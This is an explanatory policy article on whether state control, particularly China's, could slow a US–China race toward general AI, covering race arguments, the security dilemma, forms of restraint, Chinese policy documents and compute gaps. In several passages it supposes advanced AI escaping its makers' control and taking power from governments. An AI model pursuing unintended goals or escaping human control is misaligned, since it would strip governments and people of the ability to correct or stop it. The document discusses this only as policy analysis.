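# Whether state control, such as China's, can restrain a race to general AI

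## The rivalry, the technology and what restraint would mean

The United States and China build most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI), and many American politicians and executives describe them as rivals in a race towards general AI, software that could do most of the thinking work people do. Some researchers fear that the makers of such software could lose control of it, which raises the question of whether any government could slow or stop the race. China is the usual candidate because a single party governs it, and people who have watched Beijing discipline its technology companies often assume that it could end AI development by decree. Others argue that no government, however firmly it rules at home, will dare to stop while a rival keeps going.

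### The technology

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all such tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs.

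Researchers disagree about where general AI begins. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define it as AI that matches the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. They score ten abilities that psychologists test in people, such as reasoning and working memory, and weight them equally. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025, with zero for storing new long-term memories, and stronger models have come out since. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects this definition and several others, partly on the ground that human thinking is not itself general. The disagreement matters because a treaty against general AI would need a test that inspectors from both countries scored in the same way.

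The term "super intelligence" in recent American announcements can mislead readers, because it refers to AI in general. Trump ordered in September 2026 that government documents use the term for AI (Walker, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, 2026). The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Chinese state news agency's notice of the agreement uses "artificial intelligence" for the same dialogue (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026).

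A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. It learns from enormous amounts of text, images and other data, as a training program adjusts the strength of its internal connections to reduce its mistakes. Engineers do not write out the rules it follows. Training and running the model both require compute, the computing power supplied mostly by specialised chips in data centres. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

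Compute is the easiest input to AI for a government to control. Chips are physical objects, unlike ideas and code, which can be sent by email. Only a few firms can make the best chips, and a large share of the advanced ones are made in Taiwan, which China claims as its own.

### Why governments expect power from it

The economic hope rests on AI being able to do AI research. Each generation of models would then help to build a better one, and progress would speed up in what researchers call an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's forecast of a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half of those who answered saw at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. Sceptics reply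 that even brilliant inventions must go through procurement and production before they make anyone richer.

The main military hope and fear concern nuclear weapons. A country deters attack because some of its missiles would survive a first strike. Some analysts worry that superintelligence could remove that protection by finding an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers, or by designing a defence that stops every missile. A state with such a lead would have a decisive advantage, meaning it could impose its will on all others. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that this would work, because the weaker side could take countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Nobody can settle the question in advance, and a government that believes a decisive advantage is possible may act on that belief even if it is wrong.

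A third possibility is loss of control, in which advanced AI pursues goals its makers did not intend and they cannot stop it, so neither country wins. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that existing systems lacked the abilities for this but were improving in relevant ones, such as working without supervision.

### Who decides

An AI power is a state whose companies or laboratories can build models at or near the frontier. The main AI powers today are the United States and China, with the best Chinese models some months behind the best American ones. Other countries also have serious developers. Of twelve language models that Bengio and colleagues list as examples, five are Chinese, three are American, and four come from Switzerland, Canada, South Korea and France.

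In the United States, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta decide what to train, at what scale and when to release it. The White House sets policy by executive order and, through the Commerce Department, runs the export controls that limit the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Congress passes laws and controls the budget, and the courts can overturn what the president does. A president who wanted to halt AI development would probably need either a new law or a very broad reading of an existing one.

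In China, the Communist Party leadership under Xi Jinping sets the direction, and the State Council, the country's cabinet, turns it into national plans. Ministries and regulators write the detailed rules. For chatbots, the most important regulator is the Cyberspace Administration, which polices online content. Provinces and cities carry out much of this policy with their own money, and they compete with one another for AI firms and data centres. Private companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba build most of the models. Even in China, an order to stop would have to be carried out by several levels of government and by private companies.

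### The rivalry since 2017

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a domestic industry worth about $150 billion. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department barred companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips, or the equipment for making them, without a licence. Less than eight weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which brought AI to wide public attention.

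In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to reach general AI modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. Two months later DeepSeek, then a little-known company from Hangzhou, released a model that came close to OpenAI's best public one, and American technology shares fell sharply. In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan under the title *Winning the Race*. But in December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell its powerful H200 model to China under some conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as evidence that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

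The United States and China kept negotiating in 2026 while they quarrelled over AI. Before Trump visited Beijing in May, his science adviser accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). The visit produced new channels for consultation, though the specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much these would achieve. In September Trump played down public calls for an AI slowdown, and later that month he and Xi agreed in Washington on a channel for handling AI incidents, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. By November the United States had imposed new curbs on AI chips, which analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counted among the threats to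 the détente.

### Competition, races and the security dilemma

People use the word "race" too broadly, to cover commercial competition, true races and arms races. In commercial competition, companies fight for customers, several of them can prosper at once, and expected profit sets the pace. In a true race, each side sets its pace mainly by the wish to arrive before the other, so there must be a finishing line and a prize for getting there first. The American and Soviet programmes to land people on the Moon were a race in this sense. In an arms race, states build up military strength in response to each other, and there may be no finishing line. The United States and the Soviet Union kept adding nuclear warheads long after each could destroy the other.

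OpenAI and Anthropic would compete for customers even if China did not exist. There is also a race narrative, the public claim that the United States and China are in a race, whether or not they are. Trump's version is "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Whether China's leaders share this view is disputed.

Two governments can end up in an arms race that neither wanted. Suppose two states, North and South, have no wish to attack each other. North worries about hackers, so it trains a model to find flaws in the software that runs its own power grid. The same model could find flaws in South's grid. South's leaders can see the new data centre by satellite, but they cannot see what it is for. If they wrongly assume it is harmless, they may lose their electricity in a war, so they build a bigger one. North's intentions have not changed, but South is now outbuilding it, so North drops the six months of safety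 tests it had planned for its next model. After a few rounds, both have spent a great deal and are less safe than when they began, though each was only trying to protect itself.

This is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. The political scientists John Herz and Robert Jervis developed the idea. Herz named it in 1950, and Jervis argued in 1978 that it is worst when attack is easier than defence and when outsiders cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI may meet both conditions. Some analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite expect it to favour attackers, for instance by helping them to invent biological weapons. And nobody can count AI the way inspectors count planes or missiles, so two governments with the same facts may disagree about who is ahead.

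Washington defends its chip controls as protection against Chinese military AI. But when the United States proposed AI talks in July 2026, Chinese state media and commentators attributed the offer to American fear of falling behind, Asia Times reported. They expected even tighter controls to follow and predicted that these would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency.

The dilemma exists only if both sides mainly want to be safe but misread each other's intentions. If one side wants dominance, the other is right to fear it, and reassurance would be a mistake. Much of the American debate about China is over which of these situations the United States is in.

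### Capacity and will

A state's capacity to make its own AI developers stop is different from its will to do so. The assumption that China could stop AI if it chose confuses the two.

To have the capacity for restraint, a government must know who is training which models and enforce its orders on private companies, provincial officials who have paid for data centres, and the army's own laboratories. It must also keep engineers from continuing the work abroad. State control, meaning a government's power to direct what companies, researchers and local officials under it do, helps with all of these. It does much less to create the will for restraint, which depends on what leaders expect to lose in growth, in military standing and to the rival. Leaders can also use the same control to pursue the technology forcefully.

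It is hard to tell from outside whether a state lacks the capacity to restrain AI development or the will to do so. If Beijing lets its companies train ever larger models, it may be unable or unwilling to stop them. Will can also be conditional, since a government may be willing to stop only if the other side does. Restraint then depends on verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. A state's capacity also extends only to its own developers, so even complete control over China's laboratories would not let Beijing close one in California.

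### Four kinds of restraint

Restraint means deliberately slowing, capping or halting the development of more capable AI. A government might be able and willing to impose a mild form of restraint but neither able nor willing to impose a severe one.

Safety rules on products are the mildest form of restraint, and barely count as one. They govern what companies put on the market, through tests before release, labels on AI-generated content or filters against dangerous instructions. China has binding rules of this kind for chatbots. Elsewhere much is voluntary. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated their own frontier safety frameworks in 2025. Product rules may delay a release, but a company can still train whatever models it likes internally.

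A cap on compute limits either the number of calculations that go into one training run or the number of chips that one owner may operate. The European Union's AI Act already contains a figure of the first kind, 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but only to help decide which models carry extra duties. Caps become less effective as better algorithms get more out of the same chips, and Rendall and colleagues expect such algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. Recent gains have also come increasingly from refining models after their initial training and from using extra compute when they run, and a limit on initial training alone would cover neither.

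In a slowdown, developers keep building more capable models but deliberately take longer, for example by completing a fixed period of safety research before each larger training run. If only the leading country slows down, the one behind it catches up.

A halt stops the training of more capable models for a set time or until some condition is met. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a halt of at least six months on training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, but the leading companies carried on.

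Some measures that sound like restraint do not limit a country's own AI development. Export controls slow only another country's developers, and limits on use do not restrict development. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US Treasury secretary described one limit on use, an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

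### Four positions

The most pessimistic view is that China's control over its companies makes no difference, because no AI power will halt while another continues. Others think China is not racing towards general AI, and that its leaders may hold the technology back for their own reasons. A third camp, mostly American, wants the United States to stay ahead of China and use part of its lead to work on safety. Supporters of a joint slowdown believe the two governments could restrain AI together, provided each can check what the other is doing.

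## The argument that rivalry defeats state control

People who think that no AI power will halt alone often accept that Beijing has a firm grip on its companies. They expect it to use that grip to go faster. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Leadership in AI brings power, possibly a decisive advantage.
2. National leaders fear falling behind more than they fear the technology.
3. Neither side can be sure that the other has stopped.
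4. So a government that could halt its developers uses its control to speed them up instead.
5. Beneath the government, ministries, provinces and companies compete for the prize as well.

The conclusion is that central control does not bring restraint. A similar argument is the case for racing that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct in order to attack in *Against racing to AGI*. Supporters of racing assume that general AI is feasible soon, that it would give its owner a decisive advantage, that a nation's security depends on who that owner is, and that some other country is racing or soon will be. They conclude that a country should race. The argument about state control is a prediction of what states will do, so it also needs a claim about what leaders fear.

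### Support for the premises

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to give a military advantage comparable perhaps only to that of nuclear weapons. The argument that rivalry defeats state control works only if the advantage is about that large. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, there is no such thing as a GDP race, because growth has no finish line and a country that falls behind may catch up in time.

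The value of a lead also depends on how quickly AI goes from human level to far beyond it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom looked at six technologies that both Americans and Soviets pursued, from the atomic bomb to missiles with several warheads, and found that the slower side was between one month and five years behind. A lead of that size would probably be decisive if AI made the step within days, but not if it took decades. *AI as a Trojan horse race* raises a different doubt, about whether winning would benefit the winner. It compares the race to cities hurrying to drag in wooden horses before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

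The claim about fear is the hardest to check. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and worry that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than lag behind a rival. Rendall and colleagues also think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Policymakers who did so would have little fear of the technology, but they would also see less to gain from winning the race, since they would have no reason to fear that a rival will conquer the world with it. The argument best fits a leader who believes general AI would be powerful but not dangerous.

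*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) reports a consensus among its contributors that uncertainty makes traditional arms control poorly suited to general AI. Mistrust can also lead a state to reject even a generous offer. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Ronald Reagan proposed to share the missile defences the United States was planning, but Mikhail Gorbachev thought it was a trick. According to Bostrom, Gorbachev could not believe that the Americans would share their most advanced military research when they would not even share their technology for milking cows.

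Below the top leaders, competition is already intense. A working paper from the Hoover Institution (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one between the superpowers and another among about five companies. China's provinces also compete. Leaders get much of their information about the rival from people who would profit from a race. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the American lobbying about a race with China comes from the technology industry, and they compare it with past cases where groups with inside knowledge exaggerated a foreign threat. A Chinese laboratory that wanted a bigger budget would also be tempted to exaggerate.

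### From the atomic bomb to the pause letter

The fear of a rival's unseen programme is older than AI. Many of the physicists who worked on the American atomic bomb believed that they were racing Hitler, because German scientists had been the first to split a heavy nucleus. There was no close race, as *Are you really in a race?* recounts. Bostrom concluded from this that an AI project can behave as if it were in a race even when it has no competitors, as long as it does not know it has none.

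According to Bostrom, each side in a race may give up safety for a better chance of winning. He also thought that once respected scientists believed superintelligence was near, intelligence agencies would probably start watching the leading projects, and governments could quickly nationalise them. If political elites took the danger seriously enough, they might regulate or outlaw civilian work. In *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, the academic Mark Carrigan (2023) called these expectations politically naive, not least because technology firms are already part of the national security system. If Carrigan is right, a government can race with its companies without seizing them. A state that banned civilian work could also continue development in its own laboratories.

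Bostrom also criticized the common claim that holding back a technology is futile because someone else will develop it anyway. He noticed that scientists almost never say this about an increase in their funding, although by the same logic the extra money would be wasted. The double standard does make sense from a national point of view. Suppose a technology brings a small benefit to the country that develops it and a larger harm to the whole world. If each country believes that the harm will come whatever it does, each will take the benefit. Bostrom illustrated this with a joke in which a device that will destroy the world is on its way, but "we got the grant to build it!" He argued that even if someone will develop a technology anyway, it still matters when it arrives, who builds it and under what conditions.

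Bostrom hoped for collaboration, and the reading guide *Superintelligence 28* summarises his case for starting it early, while nobody yet knows who would win the race. In the same guide, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage doubts that Bostrom's simple picture of a race matches reality, since companies might invest in safety for selfish reasons, for example because customers reward it.

Politicians soon took up the language of a race. In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whichever nation led in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) reports that this view had since become commonplace in capitals. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, examined the dangers of both the race narrative and an actual race, including cutting corners on safety and a higher risk of conflict. They also looked for ways to describe AI development that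 would encourage cooperation between countries. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) built on their work and argued that a race makes precautions less likely even if it exists only as a narrative. Chatham House (2023), the London policy institute, challenged the idea of a race among states as one of four core assumptions of AI policy.

Bostrom, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh described the pressure to race as a danger that people could still reduce. The popular version of the argument is more fatalistic. A member of the Effective Altruism Forum who posts as DMMF wrote that in nearly every discussion of a pause, such as the one the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023, opponents replied that "If we don't build AGI, then China will", and that this would be worse. DMMF doubted this, because China was short of advanced chips and powerful AI might threaten the ruling party and its ideology.

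The forum's members disagreed about China's motives. One thought China's leaders already worried about global catastrophes. Another, who had spent almost a decade there, said the Chinese government faced the same pressures as any other, and that it gave up nothing by calling for safe AI while it was far behind. The second view is easier to test now that the best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones.

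Companies have also found the argument useful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite OpenAI's claim that some regulations, such as those on the use of copyrighted material, would hurt American prospects against China. A Chinese official could make the same argument about the United States.

### "No state will stop first" and "no state can stop"

The argument has a weak version, that no state will stop first, and a strong one, that no state can stop at all.

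The weak version of the argument, that rivalry keeps either government from stopping first, depends on little more than the claims about power and fear. Suspicion of secret programmes is not needed, because a government that stopped first would do so while its rival was still working openly. The argument doesn't depend on competition among provinces either. It is compatible with a treaty under which both countries stop on the same day.

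Anyone who holds the strong version has to explain why such a treaty could never work. They could claim that no inspection would ever be good enough. That was more plausible in 2014, when Bostrom wrote, in the passage that Carrigan quotes, that AI research required only a personal computer. Training a frontier model now takes a data centre full of scarce chips, which is much harder to hide. Better algorithms may eventually reduce the computing power needed and make inspection harder, but that doesn't prove inspection is impossible today.

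A treaty could also fail even if inspection worked perfectly. If Washington knew for certain that Beijing had stopped, it might stop too, or it might see a chance to win outright and keep racing. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, supporters of racing assume that each side does best by racing whatever the other does. If that assumption is right, inspection would be of little use without a penalty for cheating. But if both governments would rather stop together than win a dangerous race, reliable inspection may be most of what they need.

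"Cannot" may also mean that the state lacks the capacity to stop, because officials and companies would evade even a sincere order from the top. Only this reading depends on competition beneath the government, and evidence about Beijing's power over its companies could refute only this one.

### Whether the conclusion follows

The claims about power, fear and uncertainty give a government a reason not to halt AI development, but they do not show that it will speed up. It could let its companies develop AI at a commercial pace, or slow them slightly for safety. Speeding up makes sense only if it improves the chance of winning by enough to justify the extra danger, and if the rival does not simply speed up as well.

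AI Impacts, a research group, compares AI development to a tournament where everyone is playing chess but all the prizes are for checkers. Chess is a bad strategy for the players, however much they play it. In the same way, the fact that many people are building AI very fast does not prove that speed is in their interest.

One country's choice also affects the other's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but they find that certainty implausible and think governments can influence their opponents' choices. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that experts writing for a Cambridge University project warn that talk of an arms race can become self-fulfilling. Chinese leaders who hear often enough that America is racing to dominate them may start to fear falling behind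 for that reason alone.

The main argument is that rivalry would make a government unwilling to halt its developers, even if it could. Beijing's record of disciplining technology companies therefore does not refute it. If the argument is right, tighter state control only speeds up the race.

Proof that leaders feared the technology more than defeat would refute the claim that they fear defeat more. Speeches are poor evidence of this because leaders give up little by making them. Better evidence would be a decision to give up an advantage, such as a ban on a type of model that the rival was already using to its benefit.

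Even so, a leader with this fear might not stop alone, because the rival's AI could escape control too. Suppose a leader puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if both countries race and 15% if only the rival continues, and that the two are equally likely to win if they race and avoid catastrophe. Stopping alone would lower the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points but raise the chance of defeat from 40% to 85%. That is worth doing only if catastrophe is more than nine times as bad as defeat. A leader who thought it three times as bad would keep going, but would have a strong reason to seek a joint halt.

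### The mirror argument

If China's leaders came to fear general AI, the central control that makes the country a formidable competitor would probably also let them stop development faster than a democracy could. Only a small group at the top of the party would have to agree, and no independent court or opposition party could block the order. An American president would have to deal with both.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on years of running Intelligence Rising, a simulation game about the race for advanced AI, gives some support to the view that state control can restrain a race. The games that China "won" were often also those in which safety risks had fallen as far as possible, and AI firms generally came across as more irresponsible than either government. But these results reflect how players imagine Chinese leaders, who may behave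 quite differently. Strong safety efforts also frequently failed near the end of a game, because a state that was behind started a conflict to stop its adversary from becoming permanently dominant.

Concentrated power can also hinder restraint. If only a few people can order a halt, much depends on whether anyone can bring them bad news. Bostrom thought the subject might become taboo for officials in some countries. In the discussion DMMF started, one member asked whether people in China could openly criticise their government's handling of AI. Another, who had taught at a Chinese university, replied that the list of censored topics was short and that people there were probably free to discuss the risks of AI. Washington might also trust a Chinese halt less than Beijing would trust one written into American law, because a leader who can impose a halt overnight can lift it just as quickly.

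### What the other camps deny

Supporters of staying ahead in the race accept most of the argument, including that the prize is large and that coming second is dangerous, but they deny that a leading government must use all its control for speed. Aschenbrenner thought the United States could build a healthy lead and then "cash in" part of it for extra safety work.

Supporters of a joint slowdown argue that each side's uncertainty about the other need not last. Many also dispute the claim about fear, because both countries would lose if AI escaped human control.

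People who think China is not racing say the claim about fear does not apply to Beijing. They think its leaders have other priorities, or see more to lose from general AI than from being second to build it. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped draw attention to the race narrative in 2018, has since gone further. Rendall and colleagues quote him as concluding that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

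## The view that China is not racing and may hold general AI back

In *The most dangerous fiction*, his chapter in a 2026 book on AI, Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the race story has American origins. If he is right, the argument that rivalry defeats state control loses one of its premises, because a government that isn't trying to build general AI first has little reason to use its power over companies to speed up their work.

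Some people go further and expect China's leaders to hold general AI back deliberately. That claim needs separate evidence, because a government with no interest in a race may still let its companies build general AI as fast as their chips allow.

### Why a ruling party might fear general AI

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues that self-interest alone would make a Chinese leader who understood superintelligence forbid companies from building it. The Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and a superintelligence that nobody could control would take power from the government of the country that built it.

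Tegmark supports this with a story about Elon Musk, who met senior officials in Beijing in 2023. By Tegmark's account, Musk warned them that a superintelligence built in China would end up running the country instead of the party, and they took him seriously. Tegmark was not at the meeting, and the story depends on Musk's account, a similar version of which Musk gave in public that July. Musk also said after the trip that he expected China to regulate AI. But China's internet regulator had published draft rules for chatbots in April, weeks before he arrived, and those rules covered matters such as subversive content.

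Chinese officials do say publicly that AI could threaten the party, but usually not because they fear the AI itself, as Tegmark's argument requires. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, who runs the country's main spy agency, warned that people could use AI to wage "cognitive warfare against China" and endanger its political security. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, concludes that the leadership worries most about AI turning against the regime and much less about rogue AI wiping out humanity. A government worried about people using AI against it would want AI that it can monitor, and probably strong AI of its own to answer foreign propaganda.

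Signs of this second fear appeared two months later, in mid-November, when an article in *Qiushi*, the party's journal of theory, warned that an intelligence explosion could produce AI whose aims differ from what people expect, and that humanity might not survive it. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, considers this the most strongly worded warning of its kind from such an authoritative publication, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The article does not call for slowing down and may express only the journal's own view, but it shows that officials can now read about loss of control in the party's own press.

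The idea that the party's need for control would hold AI back has already led to one bad forecast. In 2023 some observers predicted that censorship would keep Chinese chatbots weak. No developer can guarantee that a language model will never mention the Tiananmen Square massacre, so they expected companies to weaken their models or regulators to shut down the good ones. Regulators licensed the models instead, and the best Chinese models are now some months behind the American frontier. The party accepted software it could not fully predict. It might judge more dangerous systems the same way, one release at a time, without any single release seeming likely to end its rule.

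A Chinese leader who shared Tegmark's fear would still have more reason to seek a joint halt than to stop alone, because an uncontrolled American superintelligence could also end party rule.

### AI Plus

Chinese policy better supports the claim that China is not racing. In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI Plus" policy, which promotes the use of AI in nearly every industry and part of society from 2025 to 2035. It backs research into several kinds of AI, an open-source ecosystem, and a larger supply of data, computing power and trained people. VandeHei sums up the goal as integrating AI across 90% of the economy by 2030, and notes that America has nothing like it.

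Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that the policy does not mention general AI or superintelligence. It resembles "Internet Plus", a 2015 programme to bring the internet into ordinary businesses. The motives behind it are largely domestic. China's population has shrunk for four years in a row, youth unemployment is 19%, and consumers spend too little to buy all that the factories make. Using today's AI well in hospitals and factories would help with all of these problems before general AI arrived.

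China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. A country that gets electricity a few years late does not fall under the control of the country that had it first, so leaders who see AI this way have much less to fear from coming second than an American who expects the winner to gain a decisive advantage. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, sees Beijing's view differently, describing an "all-in embrace" of a technology that Beijing treats as unlike any other of its kind.

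Companies have followed the policy, partly because they have little choice. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) reports that Chinese developers compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products. Alibaba stores the numbers inside its models at lower precision, which can halve the memory they need. ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE sell a phone whose assistant can operate other apps for the user. Brookings attributes this approach to both government policy and a shortage of advanced chips, so it is hard to tell what these companies would do if they had all the chips they wanted.

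However, AI Plus doesn't restrain anyone, and it could bring general AI closer even though the policy doesn't mention it. A factory that pays for AI helps fund the company that trains the model, and new data centres built for hospitals and banks can also train larger models.

### Speeches and plans

In April 2025, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, staged a debate between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to beat the United States to general AI, and a Skeptic, who doubts it.

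The Skeptic quotes Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier in charge of the party's science commission, who said that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition". The Believer dismisses this as diplomacy meant to keep the Americans calm, and quotes Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed Xi on AI and who in February 2025 called it the "strategic commanding height in great power competition". Neither statement is strong evidence, because Gao has far less authority than Ding, and a government that was racing and wanted to hide it could say the same thing Ding did.

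Documents written for Chinese officials are better evidence, since officials act on them. In spring 2023 the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, stressed the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", as opposed to software that does a single job. A few months later the party's newspaper explained it in the second sense. The industry ministry then included the term in a funding round, alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots. The projects it described were data centres with 1,024 chips, while American companies were building clusters a hundred times as large.

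The most important new document is China's five-year plan of March 2026, which mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as its predecessor. It says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to general AI in a major national policy document. Trivium China reads the word "explore" as a sign that Beijing is not convinced that making today's models bigger is the only way to reach it.

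The sentence can be read in opposite ways. The forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* (2026) notes that general AI takes up less than half a sentence of a 140-page document, and suggests that the planners did not understand what they were writing about. A commenter on the same post pointed out that the Chinese phrase has appeared in AI plans since 2017 and may again mean only general-purpose AI. Another reply was that a five-year plan matters more than those earlier documents because it usually affects who gets promoted. If so, provincial officials now have some reason to look for projects they can call general AI. They have a much stronger reason to spread existing AI, which the German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* identifies as the plan's focus.

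Xi has also made AI a higher priority. In July 2026 he attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai and warned against creating "new historical injustices" in the AI era. Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, took his presence as a sign that Beijing was turning AI from a technology priority into a pillar of its geopolitical strategy. This weakens the Skeptic's 2025 claim that AI is one priority among many. It does not weaken the claim that China has no state programme to reach general AI first, because neither the plan nor the speech set a date for general AI or created a central project to build it.

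### State money and founders' ambitions

The Chinese state's spending also suggests that it is not racing. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced a trillion yuan of support for AI over five years, or about $28 billion a year. The money covers robots, drones, new materials and biological manufacturing as well as chips and models, and state banks tend to avoid funding risky research. A government in a race would probably concentrate its money on a few laboratories and data centres. The Believer in the ChinaTalk debate nevertheless sees the announcement as proof of commitment.

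The founders of China's AI companies are far more ambitious than the plans. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called it "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, argued that because wages make up about half of the world's economic output, AI that could do most human work would create the largest industry on earth. In September 2025 he described general AI as only a step toward superintelligence.

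Other Chinese executives and scientists are less sure. Robin Li of Baidu has said that nobody knows how to reach general AI, and some prominent scientists believe that AI will need a body to learn from the physical world. An American laboratory that believes larger language models will lead to general AI has a clearer reason than they do to buy as many chips as it can.

By late 2026 Chinese companies were talking openly about AI that improves itself. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improvement "a very plain" idea, jacquesthibs reports. Chinese companies now seem to him to take general AI seriously, but not superintelligence. If he is right, this is dangerous, because a company that expects to build a very capable assistant has less reason to be careful than one that expects to build something it could lose control of.

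ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic won the debate, especially on government policy, but considered the question flawed because it treats China as a single actor. Some founders dream of general AI, while officials want practical results and investors hesitate. These differences make a national race less likely, but they also mean that the lack of a state programme does not restrain companies that want general AI for their own reasons. Whether Beijing could stop those companies if it decided to depends on its legal powers.

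### How far behind China is

If China is far behind the United States, it may look relaxed only because it can't win. Its models are only slightly behind, but it has far less compute.

VandeHei puts the best Chinese models about half a year behind the best American ones, but warns that there is no reliable way to measure the gap and that every release changes the estimate. China has not yet caught up, although RAND predicted in *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that it would probably match American models that year. The gap may have widened recently. Parekh says in *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026) that the American lead has grown to nine months, from between three and six, as Washington and American laboratories moved to cut off smuggled chips, rented computing power and the use of American models' outputs to train Chinese ones.

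The last of these methods is called distillation. A company asks a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which is cheaper than discovering everything from scratch. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories of doing this on a large scale. Brookings thinks distillation explains only part of China's success, because Chinese laboratories have also published real innovations.

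The most detailed evidence on compute comes from Horinger in Inner Mongolia, where Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has one of the country's largest AI data centres. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, bought satellite photographs of the site and counted the cooling units on and around the buildings. They used the count to estimate roughly how much heat the buildings can get rid of, and so how much electricity the computers inside can use. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) combines this estimate with Huawei's chip sales and estimates that about 113,000 Huawei chips were running there. Their total computing power equals that of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the usual unit of comparison, though the true figure could be from 36,000 to 141,000.

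Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of the largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028. Only two of the other Chinese sites they examined closely are likely to match Horinger or slightly exceed it.

Still, one of the Skeptic's arguments is now out of date. In early 2025 the Skeptic could say that nobody in China was building clusters of 100,000 chips. A single campus in Horinger now has more than 100,000, though the chips are weaker than Nvidia's and probably serve many different customers.

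The gap begins with chip production. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each is less powerful. AI chips also need fast memory, and Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

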